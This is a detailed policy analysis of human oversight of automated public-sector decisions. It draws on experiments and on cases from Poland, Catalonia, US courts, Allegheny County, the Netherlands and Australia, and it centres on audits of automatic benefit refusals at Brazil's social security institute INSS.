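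The most promising recent result comes from requiring written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were sound and four had planted flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. The main comparison covered 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion. Those who had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, against 65% among those who did not. The students who wrote reasons did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions (86%, against 81%).

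The students caught more errors without rejecting more good advice, which supports requiring officials to give their own reasons, as the CGU's new ordinance does. But the students gave many superficial reasons and still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Nobody knows whether the effect would hold for an official who has to write reasons for dozens of pension claims every day.

### Advice before a decision and review after a complaint

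Errors planted in experiments are probably much more common than those most agencies' software makes. Half of the suggestions given to the students were flawed, as were 12 of the last 40 given to the radiologists. If 2% of an agency's automated refusals are wrong, a reviewer will see 49 correct refusals for every wrong one and may stop looking for errors. Behaviour can also change once the novelty wears off. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's evaluation of a caseworker chatbot, included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles during which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

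Software can also mislead people without giving wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Failing to act matters for automatic underpayments, where the software grants the pension and nothing on the screen suggests a problem. An experiment that tests people only with wrong refusals would not measure this kind of error.

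The biggest gap in the experimental evidence concerns review on request. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which resembles prior approval. The caseworkers, radiologists and bankers worked this way too, and none of them heard from someone disputing a decision already made.

A complaint could make errors much easier to catch. De Brito's daughter could have told a reviewer that the record had her mother's sex wrong, and the reviewer would have known where to look. But an official may hesitate to reverse an agency decision, particularly if many complaints are unfounded. Researchers could measure both effects by giving reviewers the same refused claims, some with the claimant's complaint attached and some without, and telling only half of the reviewers that the agency had already refused the claims.

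## What agency records show about officials and algorithms

Agency records show how officials use an algorithm when they have real caseloads and supervisors, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But the records usually show only how often officials departed from the software's advice, not whether they were right to do so. The most informative cases come from a court where chance determined whether the judge saw a score, and from a hotline where a fault gave staff wrong scores.

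### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program took eight of its 24 answers, such as age and sex, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The program added up the points and assigned a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, got almost no help in practice.

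Counsellors could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half (49.3%) of counsellors had made a change at least once, so lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the low rate. They had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept one, and they saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail, and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

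Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December of that year took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes.

Even so, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors who disliked the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. The form listed 22 possible answers about what made it hard to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people without a fixed address. Counsellors might also look for a health problem that the form did recognise, or make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Cases where a counsellor overrules the program by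 picking answers to fit a profile appear in the statistics as agreement.

This hidden discretion did not necessarily help the unemployed, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal the profile. In its training material, the ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile if someone's attitude did not match his answers. Some of the recorded changes may therefore have hurt people their counsellor distrusted.

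Officials who agreed with the results did not necessarily approve of the system. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to land in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool used. The government then chose to abolish the system by December 2019.

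In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returns to the Polish case and argues that research on oversight focuses too much on people's cognitive limits. She identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four groups of factors that shaped what counsellors did. If she is right, a course on automation bias would have achieved little in Poland, because it would not have removed the green warning or given counsellors more than five minutes per person.

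### Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their sentence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter either 10 or 43 items into the program. About 100 "validators" then check whether the resulting risk level fits the data. The result informs decisions on temporary leave, transfers and parole.

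A justice department official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is the official's estimate from an interview, not a published count. The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, also reports that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases, which is another example of the mass sign-off problem. Prisoners can hardly contest the result because judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, although the later SCHUFA judgment might now help some of them.

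High agreement is weak evidence that the tool is any good. In an official study from 2014, RisCanvi had rated as medium or high risk 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, but also 43% of those who did not. Most prisoners did not reoffend, so more than four in five of those rated medium or high risk were people who did not reoffend. Such a rating can still be reasonable if the person had, say, a one-in-five chance of reoffending. But a validator who confirmed all these ratings would mostly have confirmed them for people who did not reoffend.

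Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by a data firm with access to official records, gives a more extreme example. The short version of the tool did not give a high rating to any prisoner who later broke the terms of a sentence. About 0.5% of cases involved such a breach, and the tool wrongly gave a high rating to 3.6% of prisoners who did not commit one. A validator who approved every result would have been right about 96% of the time but would have missed every breach.

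The auditors found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the long version, but the short version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and prisoners under 30. The software had no documentation, and only one outside consultant could readily explain or change it. Dribia examined the algorithm's results separately from the procedures that staff follow afterwards, so the audit does not show how many of these errors the validators caught.

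Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, officials who overrode it more often might keep more people in prison without making better predictions.

The agreement rate also leaves out prisoners whom staff failed to assess. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or it had expired. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but the update would not help prisoners whom staff had not assessed.

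*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of RisCanvi and the Spanish risk tool VioGén, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The Catalan agreement rate is consistent with that conclusion but can't prove it.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of results that officials change. It depends on the same three quantities as the effect of review on errors: *e*, the share of results that are wrong, and *c* and *w*, the shares of wrong and correct results that officials change. If *r* is the override rate, then

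*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

An agency that knows only *r* has one equation with three unknowns. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 cases with two possible outcomes, and each office changes 58 results (0.58%, the Polish rate).

| Office | Wrong results from the software | Wrong results put right | Correct results made wrong | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful staff | 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
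| Poor software, passive staff | 1,000 | 58 | 0 | 942 |
| Perfect software, careless changes | 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 |

The three offices would report the same figure to their ministry. A low rate could therefore reflect excellent oversight or almost none, and a high rate could mean that officials are correcting the software's bad decisions or overriding its good ones.

Still, the override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors officials openly corrected. If they openly changed 0.58% of results, they corrected at most 0.58% that way. If experts then re-examined a random sample of cases and found that 5% of the software's results were wrong, those changes would have corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change was right. An agency that publishes its override rate without an error rate from such a sample has either withheld the more important figure or never collected it.

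The direction of the changes also matters. A job centre that moves ten people out of the third profile makes as many overrides as one that moves ten people into it, but with the opposite effect. A benefits agency should count changes from refusal to grant separately from changes from grant to refusal.

### Judges with risk scores

American judges depart from algorithms much more often than Polish counsellors did. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding bail. The assessment rated a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a crime before trial as low, moderate or high. The law favoured release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could decide otherwise.

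In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases. She found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Because the law applied to the whole state at once, Stevenson had to compare periods before and after it, so other changes at the time could have affected the results.

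Kentucky judges also used their freedom unevenly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a separate study by Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention widened after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for different regional trends, so she and Albright disagree about how much of the change to attribute to the tool. The differences within counties are the more troubling part of Albright's result because geography does not explain them.

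Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and over time judges seemed to use the scores less. Part of the explanation was that the algorithm gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges went on treating youth as a reason for leniency.

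Many of those lenient sentences look like mistakes when measured by reoffending. But a judge who thinks that a 19-year-old is less to blame is pursuing a purpose that the score leaves out, not misreading the score. Supporters of individual justice want to protect this kind of judgment.

The cleanest evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the first randomised field test of how a risk score affects judges. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risks that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence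 lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) tested whether the score made the decisions more accurate. Judges were accurate if they required cash bail from people who would otherwise have missed court or offended, and released the rest without it. This is hard to measure because nobody sees how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it, but the random assignment helps. The score did not make judges more accurate, and its recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions.

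The judges in this trial made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, but they gained little from seeing its score. They had information about the arrest that the score lacked, which may explain the result. The trial took place in one county, and other judges may react differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, and tests how much their behaviour changes the measured effect.

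A newer randomised trial in Utah uses the same type of score. The researchers could see everything available to the judges, so they can better account for why a judge released one person and detained another. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone, and to look for a better way to score defendants.

Other bail research is much less favorable to overrides. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the random assignment of cases to judges to study cases in which a judge overrode an algorithm. They found differences between judges that a court-wide average would hide. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

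Judges may also notice errors in one direction more than the other. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of these cases in which judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Both tendencies benefited defendants. Nobody knows whether a benefits official would be as generous to claimants, or would be more suspicious of wrong grants than of wrong refusals.

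### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can protect people from a faulty algorithm comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for calls to its child-welfare hotline. Call workers decide whether the county should investigate the family. The score uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be taken from home later or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

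Some database queries then wrongly returned zeros, so the program calculated scores from incomplete family histories. No ethics committee would have let researchers introduce such errors into real reports of child abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county began using the tool, excluding those the law required it to investigate.

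| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11–15 but should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a shown score of 11–15 | Around 30% |
| All calls marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly marked as mandatory | 57% |

If workers had followed the score blindly, the first two figures would have been about the same. Workers sent truly high-risk families for investigation at about the same rate however low the displayed score. Investigators who visited the families tended to confirm these choices. Among investigated families with scores of 11–15, they accepted more than half of those with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

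The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the calls that should have had the mandatory label, up from 58%. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, which suggests that workers were choosing better. They investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children than before, so the racial gap did not grow.

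Workers were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. They still sent 57% of the wrongly marked families for investigation, and below the top range they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores. The Allegheny study suggests that staff are better at noticing dangers the software missed than at dismissing its false alarms. This matters for benefits agencies, where a fraud flag on an honest pensioner is also a false alarm.

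There are other reasons for caution. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The workers may not have noticed any fault and may have judged each call by what the caller said and what the county's records contained, both of which reflected the family's true history better than the faulty score did. That would protect a family just as well, but only if workers have information besides the score and use it.

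De-Arteaga and colleagues think several working conditions helped. Workers kept access to the full records and had time to inspect them. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and new recruits might not develop the same skill. The tool didn't explain its score. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

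### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials also received a score without an explanation, with disastrous results. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to rate applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they were not told why the model had given a family a high score. The model's factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

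The arrangement was fairly good on paper, because the algorithm only chose whom to check and an official examined the file before the family lost any money. But an official who does not know why a file was flagged cannot tell whether the suspicion is reasonable. She can look for irregularities, but most people's paperwork contains a few. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a demand for the whole year's benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

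Tens of thousands of parents got into serious trouble. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The missing explanation cannot fully account for the difference between this case and Allegheny County, because workers there did not get one either. The Allegheny workers could judge without the score whether a call suggested that a child was in danger. The Dutch officials were looking for faults in files that a person or a model had already flagged as suspect. The selection of files also mattered more than any single check. If a model selects mainly the files of foreign parents, most of the irregularities officials find will be among foreign parents, even if they treat each file fairly.

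The algorithm was only one of the causes. The tax administration pursued some groups of parents without using it, and interpreted the law as requiring full repayment for even small failings. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. Even an official who knew exactly why the system had flagged a family would still have had to apply the same rule.

### Robodebt

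Australia's welfare agency had long compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the two did not match, an official investigated, asking the employer for pay details if necessary. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government largely replaced the official with software that averaged income.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office recorded A$26,000 for the year. The software spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, assigning the student an income of A$1,000 in each, including those on benefits. It then calculated a debt that did not exist. The student had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

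An official who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes. The agency saved its staff this work by leaving it to recipients, and many paid because they could not find the documents or assumed that the government was right. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. A class action settlement followed, worth about A$1.8 billion including cancelled debts and refunds. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

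Robodebt is strong evidence that someone should check the facts before the state claims money, but weaker evidence that a reviewer would have stopped the scheme. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before the software did, and ministers and senior managers kept the scheme going despite complaints and legal doubts. If the agency had hired reviewers and told them that averaging was acceptable proof, they would have confirmed the debts. Stopping the scheme took people who could challenge the rule itself, in the end through the courts.

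### Working conditions in the better and worse cases

Officials did best where they could form a view without the software. The Allegheny workers had the call and the family's records, and the Dane County judges had the police account and sometimes the defence lawyer's. The Polish counsellors met each person face to face, but they spent most of the five-minute interview filling in the program's form.

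Robodebt and the Dutch affair show a limit of human review. Reviewers can correct a wrong fact, but they have to apply the rule they are given. If the rule is unlawful or absurdly harsh, giving the reviewer the file and plenty of time will not help the affected person much, unless the reviewer can refer the rule to someone with the power to suspend it.

Agencies also affect the result by what they require of officials who disagree with the algorithm. In Poland, only counsellors who changed the profile had to write a justification, so agreeing was always quicker and safer. In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to approve any disagreement with the highest scores, yet workers still declined to investigate 34% of the calls marked as mandatory. An extra step does not stop officials from using their judgment if they have good grounds and expect a supervisor to listen. The county also lacked the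 resources to investigate every call, which put pressure on workers to decline some.

The Polish rule suggests that reviewers should have to give reasons whether they confirm or reverse a decision. Students in the experiment on written justifications had to explain their choice whether they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion, and they caught more errors. A benefits agency that demands reasons only from officials who reverse a refusal would be copying the Polish rule. To make the effort equal, it would also have to ask the official who confirms Josélia de Brito's refusal to write down which document shows her age and sex, and what it says.

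## Automatic benefit denials at Brazil's social security institute

Poland's job centres recorded how often counsellors changed a result, but not how many results were wrong. In Brazil, the federal audit court (TCU) examined claims that INSS had refused and estimated that 10.94% of the automatic refusals were wrongful, compared with 13.2% of the refusals by officials, according to Anota Manaus. Anyone who wants officials to check the software therefore has to explain why officials would do that more accurately than they decide claims themselves.

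### From claim to decision

People claim through the Meu INSS app and website or by telephone. The institute's internal audit of January 2026 and CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal controller, describe what happens next:

1. The claimant answers questions and can attach documents in labelled slots, such as one for proof of a stable union. The software registers that a slot contains a file but does not read the file. It ignores anything in the general "other documents" slot or added after filing.
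2. The software compares the claim with government databases, above all the CNIS, the national register of people's jobs, earnings and contributions.
3. It marks the claim with codes called "divergences". Despite the name, a divergence need not be a conflict. It is any feature that matters for the outcome, for example that someone claiming an assistance benefit is missing from the register of low-income families. Some divergences permit an automatic grant, while others permit only an automatic refusal.
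4. A tool called Workflow checks whether the combination of answers, divergences and labelled attachments matches a "scenario" that staff have defined.
5. If it does, Workflow runs the scripted action for that scenario. It asks for more documents, refuses the claim, or sends it to the benefit system, which can grant it. Officials handle the claims that the software does not finish.

The machine-learning tool that looks for new scenarios is called Decision Support (STD).

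For urban pensions, the software also runs a simulation that treats every period of work in the CNIS, and every period the claimant has added, as valid. If the total is still too low, it refuses the claim. This test is generous, and most people who fail it probably have no right to a pension yet. But CGU pointed out that INSS's own rules require it to examine every request to correct the CNIS, including those made as part of a claim, and an instant refusal skips that examination. CGU suggested that the system create a task for an official to look at the correction even after the refusal. Human review would then be automatic, but only for claimants who had tried to correct their record.

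A reviewer would have trouble finding out which rule the software applied. In October 2025 INSS's internal auditors counted 623 scenarios, 536 of them active, for the six benefit types they examined. The database listed only a code and a name for each, and the responsible unit told the auditors that it had no consolidated description of them. Few people could have explained the scenarios from memory, because in October 2022 only two permanent officials worked directly on automatic decisions, or twelve including those who worked on them indirectly, in an agency with more than 19,000 staff.

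### The surge in automatic refusals

INSS began automating decisions on one type of pension in 2017, but automatic refusals became common only in 2022. CGU compared 2022 with 2021 for five types of benefit.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grants | 285,989 | 455,829 |
| Automatic refusals | 204,275 | 869,558 |
| Refusals as a share of automatic decisions | 41.7% | 65.6% |
| Refusals as a share of officials' decisions | 53.0% | 50.9% |
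| Refusals as a share of all decisions | 51.6% | 54.5% |

Automatic refusals more than quadrupled, but the overall refusal rate rose by only about three percentage points. Much of the increase may therefore consist of claims that officials would have refused anyway, though almost certainly not all of it does.

In August 2022 INSS introduced a new scenario for urban maternity pay. Claimants had to state on the form whether they had stopped paid work from the start of their leave, and anyone who answered "no" was automatically refused. The law requires only a temporary break, but the wording did not make this clear, so a woman who planned to return to her job could easily answer "no". Officials had seldom refused claims on the ground that the woman kept working, perhaps because this is hard to prove. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and software issued 51,883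 of them.

INSS later reworded the question, but it was still causing refusals in 2025. In a sample of 50 maternity claims, the internal auditors found two that had been refused because of it, although the CNIS showed that both women had been off work. One claimed again and was granted the benefit after an official examined her case. The other had no right to the benefit because she lacked the required insurance status at the time, but INSS had refused her for the wrong reason.

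There were even more refusals of this kind for the assistance benefit for disabled people. In 2022 software refused 120,220 claims because the claimant appeared to have a job. Old jobs often still appear as current in the CNIS because nobody entered an end date. INSS also refused claims because claimants had declared paid work, even informal work, in the low-income register. On 30 December 2022 the government ordered that such a declaration could not by itself justify a refusal. In January 2023 INSS refused 112 claims on this ground, 28 of them automatically.

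INSS changed the rule after 120,000 refusals. It might have done so sooner if officials had reviewed even a few hundred of them in the first months and reported the rule.

Reviewers would have been less useful against the rule on missing documents. Software refuses an assistance claim if, more than 35 days after INSS asked for documents, the claimant has neither sent them nor booked an appointment to do so. For the disability benefit, these automatic refusals rose from an average of 342 a month in early 2022 to 9,019 a month from August. CGU thought INSS's general rules required it either to decide on the evidence it had or to wait 75 days. INSS replied that the longer period applied only in special situations. A reviewer inside INSS would have had to accept INSS's reading and confirm the refusals.

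### Refusals based on misunderstood questions

INSS wanted software to decide 55% of completed benefit claims by the end of 2025. Its only indicator for automation counted grants and denials together, so a wrongful denial counted towards the target as much as a correct grant. In the first half of that year, software decided 543,419 claims for the six benefit types covered by the internal audit and denied 280,231 of them, or 52%.

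The auditors examined 261 automatic refusals of social security benefits. In 110 of them (42%), the software based the refusal on answers that conflicted with the claimant's attachments or with the CNIS. The problem was much worse for benefits where the software does not check the answers against a database.

| Benefit | Refusals examined | Refusals resting on inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
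| Survivors' pension | 60 | 46 (77%) |
| Benefit for prisoners' families | 56 | 35 (63%) |
| Maternity pay and the two main pensions | 145 | 29 (20%) |

These figures are somewhat rough. For survivors' pensions, INSS's auditors report contradictions in 37 files but say that inconsistent answers decided the outcome in 46.

Many of the mistakes are easy to understand. Three representatives claiming a survivor's pension for children aged one, nine and twelve answered that the child was "emancipated", a legal status none of the children was old enough to have. Other people said they had no documents to prove a stable union, then attached some in the slot labelled for such documents. The software had registered both the answer and the file, so a rule could have sent such claims to an official without using machine learning or reading the documents.

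INSS's ordinance on automation states that the software applies the same criteria as an official and reaches the same result, but this cannot be true where an official would open the attachments or notice a child's age.

The auditors concluded that, with consistent answers, the 110 claims could have gone to an official, led to a request for documents, or ended in an automatic grant. They did not decide the claims again, so the 42% is not an error rate. Some of the claims would still have failed, like the maternity claim from the woman without insurance status.

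The claimants' later claims are better evidence of how many refusals were wrong. Of the 261 claimants, 78 claimed again, including one who filed ten claims within six months. Fifteen of the 261 (6%) eventually got the benefit, in each case after analysis by an official. That is encouraging for human review, but the number is small, and a new claim may contain better answers or new documents. The 15 also do not include everyone with a valid claim, because most people had not claimed again and some who had were still without a favourable decision.

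INSS's rules already required human review in some cases. When databases neither confirm nor contradict the years of farm work that someone declares, an official is supposed to examine the documents or ask for more. The auditors list nine rural claims that the software refused without either step. Two of these claimants would have had enough years for a pension if they had proved the unconfirmed periods. This requirement had no effect in these nine cases because nobody had built it into the automated process. The unit responsible for insured people's records agreed that the automation appeared to conflict with the rules.

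The form for the special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome was the hardest to understand. It included a question on whether the claimant had "opted for B60", the internal code for that pension, but did not explain the code or the effect of the answer. In 24 of 36 refused claims, the answer was "no". The files contained refusal notices with no reasons. Software decided 563 of these claims in six months and refused 541, although the ordinance on automation did not mention this pension.

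Incomplete files would also make human review harder. In 241 of the 261 social security cases, the file lacked some of the required extracts from INSS's systems. In 2023, CGU had found that the refusal notices in a sample of 65 gave a clear reason and explained how to appeal. But a notice can give a clear reason even when the file lacks the records needed to check it.

### Grants that pay too little

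Automatic grants can also be wrong. The internal auditors compared 60 automatically granted pensions with the simulated amounts claimants saw when they applied. The pension was lower than simulated in 29 cases and higher in 20. In the worst case, the simulation showed 5,776 reais a month and INSS granted 2,539.

The two amounts differ because the simulation counts periods of work flagged as doubtful in the CNIS, while the granted pension excludes them. The simulated amount is therefore not necessarily correct. But some claimants could have resolved the doubt with a document, and the system granted the lower pension without requesting it.

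In June 2026 the TCU ruled on a separate audit of automatic grants. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that the court criticised the system for favouring speed over the best benefit for the claimant. The court gave INSS up to 180 days to make changes so that claimants receive the undisputed amount and formal notice of any unresolved issue that could increase it. If the period runs from the ruling on 10 June, it ends on 7 December.

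The internal auditors had recommended a stricter rule, under which INSS would block an automatic grant with unresolved data until the claimant had been able to send documents or had chosen to go ahead. The TCU's solution seems better for most people because they have some income while they look for old payslips, but it still depends on the claimant understanding the notice and acting on it. In the first half of 2025, INSS received 1,294 requests to revise automatically granted pensions, and claimants disputed the amount in 1,148 of them. Others may have accepted too little without realising it.

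### Wrongful denials by officials

The TCU compared officials' refusals in 2023 with automatic refusals from January to May 2024. The comparison leaves out incapacity and assistance benefits, among others. Minister Aroldo Cedraz, who led the case, considered the volume of errors above the acceptable limit.

The two rates describe separate groups, so they cannot be added. *No INSS, 24,14% de indeferimentos são indevidos* (Imenes, 2025) adds the TCU's rates for officials (13.2%) and software (10.94%) to conclude that almost a quarter of refusals were wrongful. The combined rate must lie between the two, whatever the size of each group. If officials and software each refused 1,000 claims, about 132 and 109 of those refusals would be wrongful, or 12% of the total.

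The comparison does not show that software decides the same claims better than officials do. Software finishes many of the simple cases, so officials get more of the complicated ones, and the TCU expects this to continue as automation spreads. The periods also differ, and chance may explain part of the two-percentage-point gap. The software's error rate could also be too low, because the TCU found inconsistencies that might have led to a wrong refusal in another 28.64% of the automatic cases. If a quarter of those refusals were wrongful, the error rate would be about 18%.

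Still, officials clearly make many mistakes, and their working conditions may explain why. INSS pays more to staff who meet productivity targets. Officials told the TCU that management valued output far more than quality, and 73% agreed that their workload kept them from following changes in the law. Some took technical questions to a WhatsApp group of colleagues because it was quicker than the official channel. Reviewers working under the same targets would have a reason to confirm refusals quickly.

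INSS partly disputes this account. It told reporters that its quality programme, Supertec, had checked almost 30,000 cases in a year and upheld the final decision in 91.8% of them. That figure appears to cover all decisions, including grants, so it is compatible with a 13.2% error rate among refusals. In written answers in March 2026, INSS (2026) reported a conformity rate of 84% for 2025. A case may fail a conformity check because of a missing step even if the outcome is right, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that decisions got worse.

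Supertec has also left the work of many officials unchecked. Imenes reports that 57% of officials who completed a claim in 2021 had none of their work checked for quality. In March 2025, INSS set up a pilot programme to check automatic decisions, but the internal auditors had found no results from it by the time they finished their tests.

The 13.2% is the share of officials' refusals that were wrong, so it does not predict how well they would review the software's refusals. That depends on the share of valid claims they recognise. The 2022 figures give a rough estimate of that share. Officials granted 2,003,675 claims that year and refused 2,076,402. If 13.2% of those refusals were wrongful and all the grants were right, about 2.28 million claims were valid and officials recognised 88% of them.

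That probably overstates how well reviewers would do. The 2022 figures include assistance benefits, which the TCU left out, and some grants must have been wrong. Reviewers would also see the software's refusal first, and the valid claims that reached them would be those that look invalid in the records.

### How many people ask, and who recovers

The number of people who appeal to the CRPS, the social security appeals council, is the best guide to how many would use a right to review on request. Applicants appealed 6.8% of the refusals INSS issued in 2022, the same share as in 2021. The appeal rate calculated from CGU's figures was 5.8% for automatic refusals (50,464 of 869,558) and 7.2% for refusals by officials.

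People whose claims were refused automatically were therefore slightly less likely to appeal. Perhaps more of them had no case, or they found the refusal harder to understand. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Automatic refusals rose sharply in the second half of 2022, and the auditors extracted the data in February 2023, so many of these people had had little time to appeal.

Claiming again is much more common than appealing. In the internal audit's sample, 30% claimed again, which makes sense if an appeal takes nine months and a new claim is possible after 30 days. The new claims also lengthen the queue, so a wrongful denial that looks like a quick decision in the statistics can use up the time it was supposed to save INSS.

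The TCU also looked at how people eventually got their benefits. It found that 27% did so through a review, 13% through the courts and 37% through a new claim. Anota Manaus describes these as percentages of the "sample of refused claims", but they make more sense as percentages of the wrongful denials. It is hard to believe that 77% of all the people INSS refused later received the benefit if only 11% to 13% of refusals were wrongful. On that reading, 23% of the people wrongly refused were still without the benefit when the TCU checked.

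INSS can also reopen a claim on its own initiative, at any time, if its internal checks find an inconsistency or a failure in the exchange of data between systems. The system reopens a claim automatically only for certain technical failures, such as when Workflow closes it without sending all the necessary data to the benefit system. A wrong analysis based on complete data does not trigger automatic reopening, so someone in Josélia de Brito's position would have her claim reopened in this way only if an internal check found the error.

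Staff who notice a fault in the automation can report it on a feedback form. They sent 348 reports between January and October 2022. One official followed up on them, with no fixed schedule, and CGU could not tell from the records whether INSS had corrected the problems.

### An estimate of what review would correct

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrongful denials INSS would correct under different rules. It rests on four assumptions:

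- The TCU's error rate of 10.94% applies to the 280,231 automatic refusals of early 2025, which gives about 30,700 wrongful denials.
- Reviewers reverse 60% of the wrongful denials they see.
- A review takes 15 minutes.
- People with valid claims are no more likely to ask for a review than people without.

| Who gets a review | Cases | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongful denials left | Staff hours |
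|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software refuses | 280,231 | 18,400 | 12,300 | 70,100 |
| 30% who ask, as many as claimed again | 83,700 | 5,500 | 25,200 | 20,900 |
| 10% who ask | 28,000 | 1,840 | 28,800 | 7,000 |
| 5.8% who ask, as many as appealed in 2022 | 16,300 | 1,070 | 29,600 | 4,100 |

If one person in ten requests a review, automatically reviewing every refusal would correct ten times as many errors as review on request and take ten times as many hours. Each corrected denial takes about 3.8 hours in every row because of the fourth assumption.

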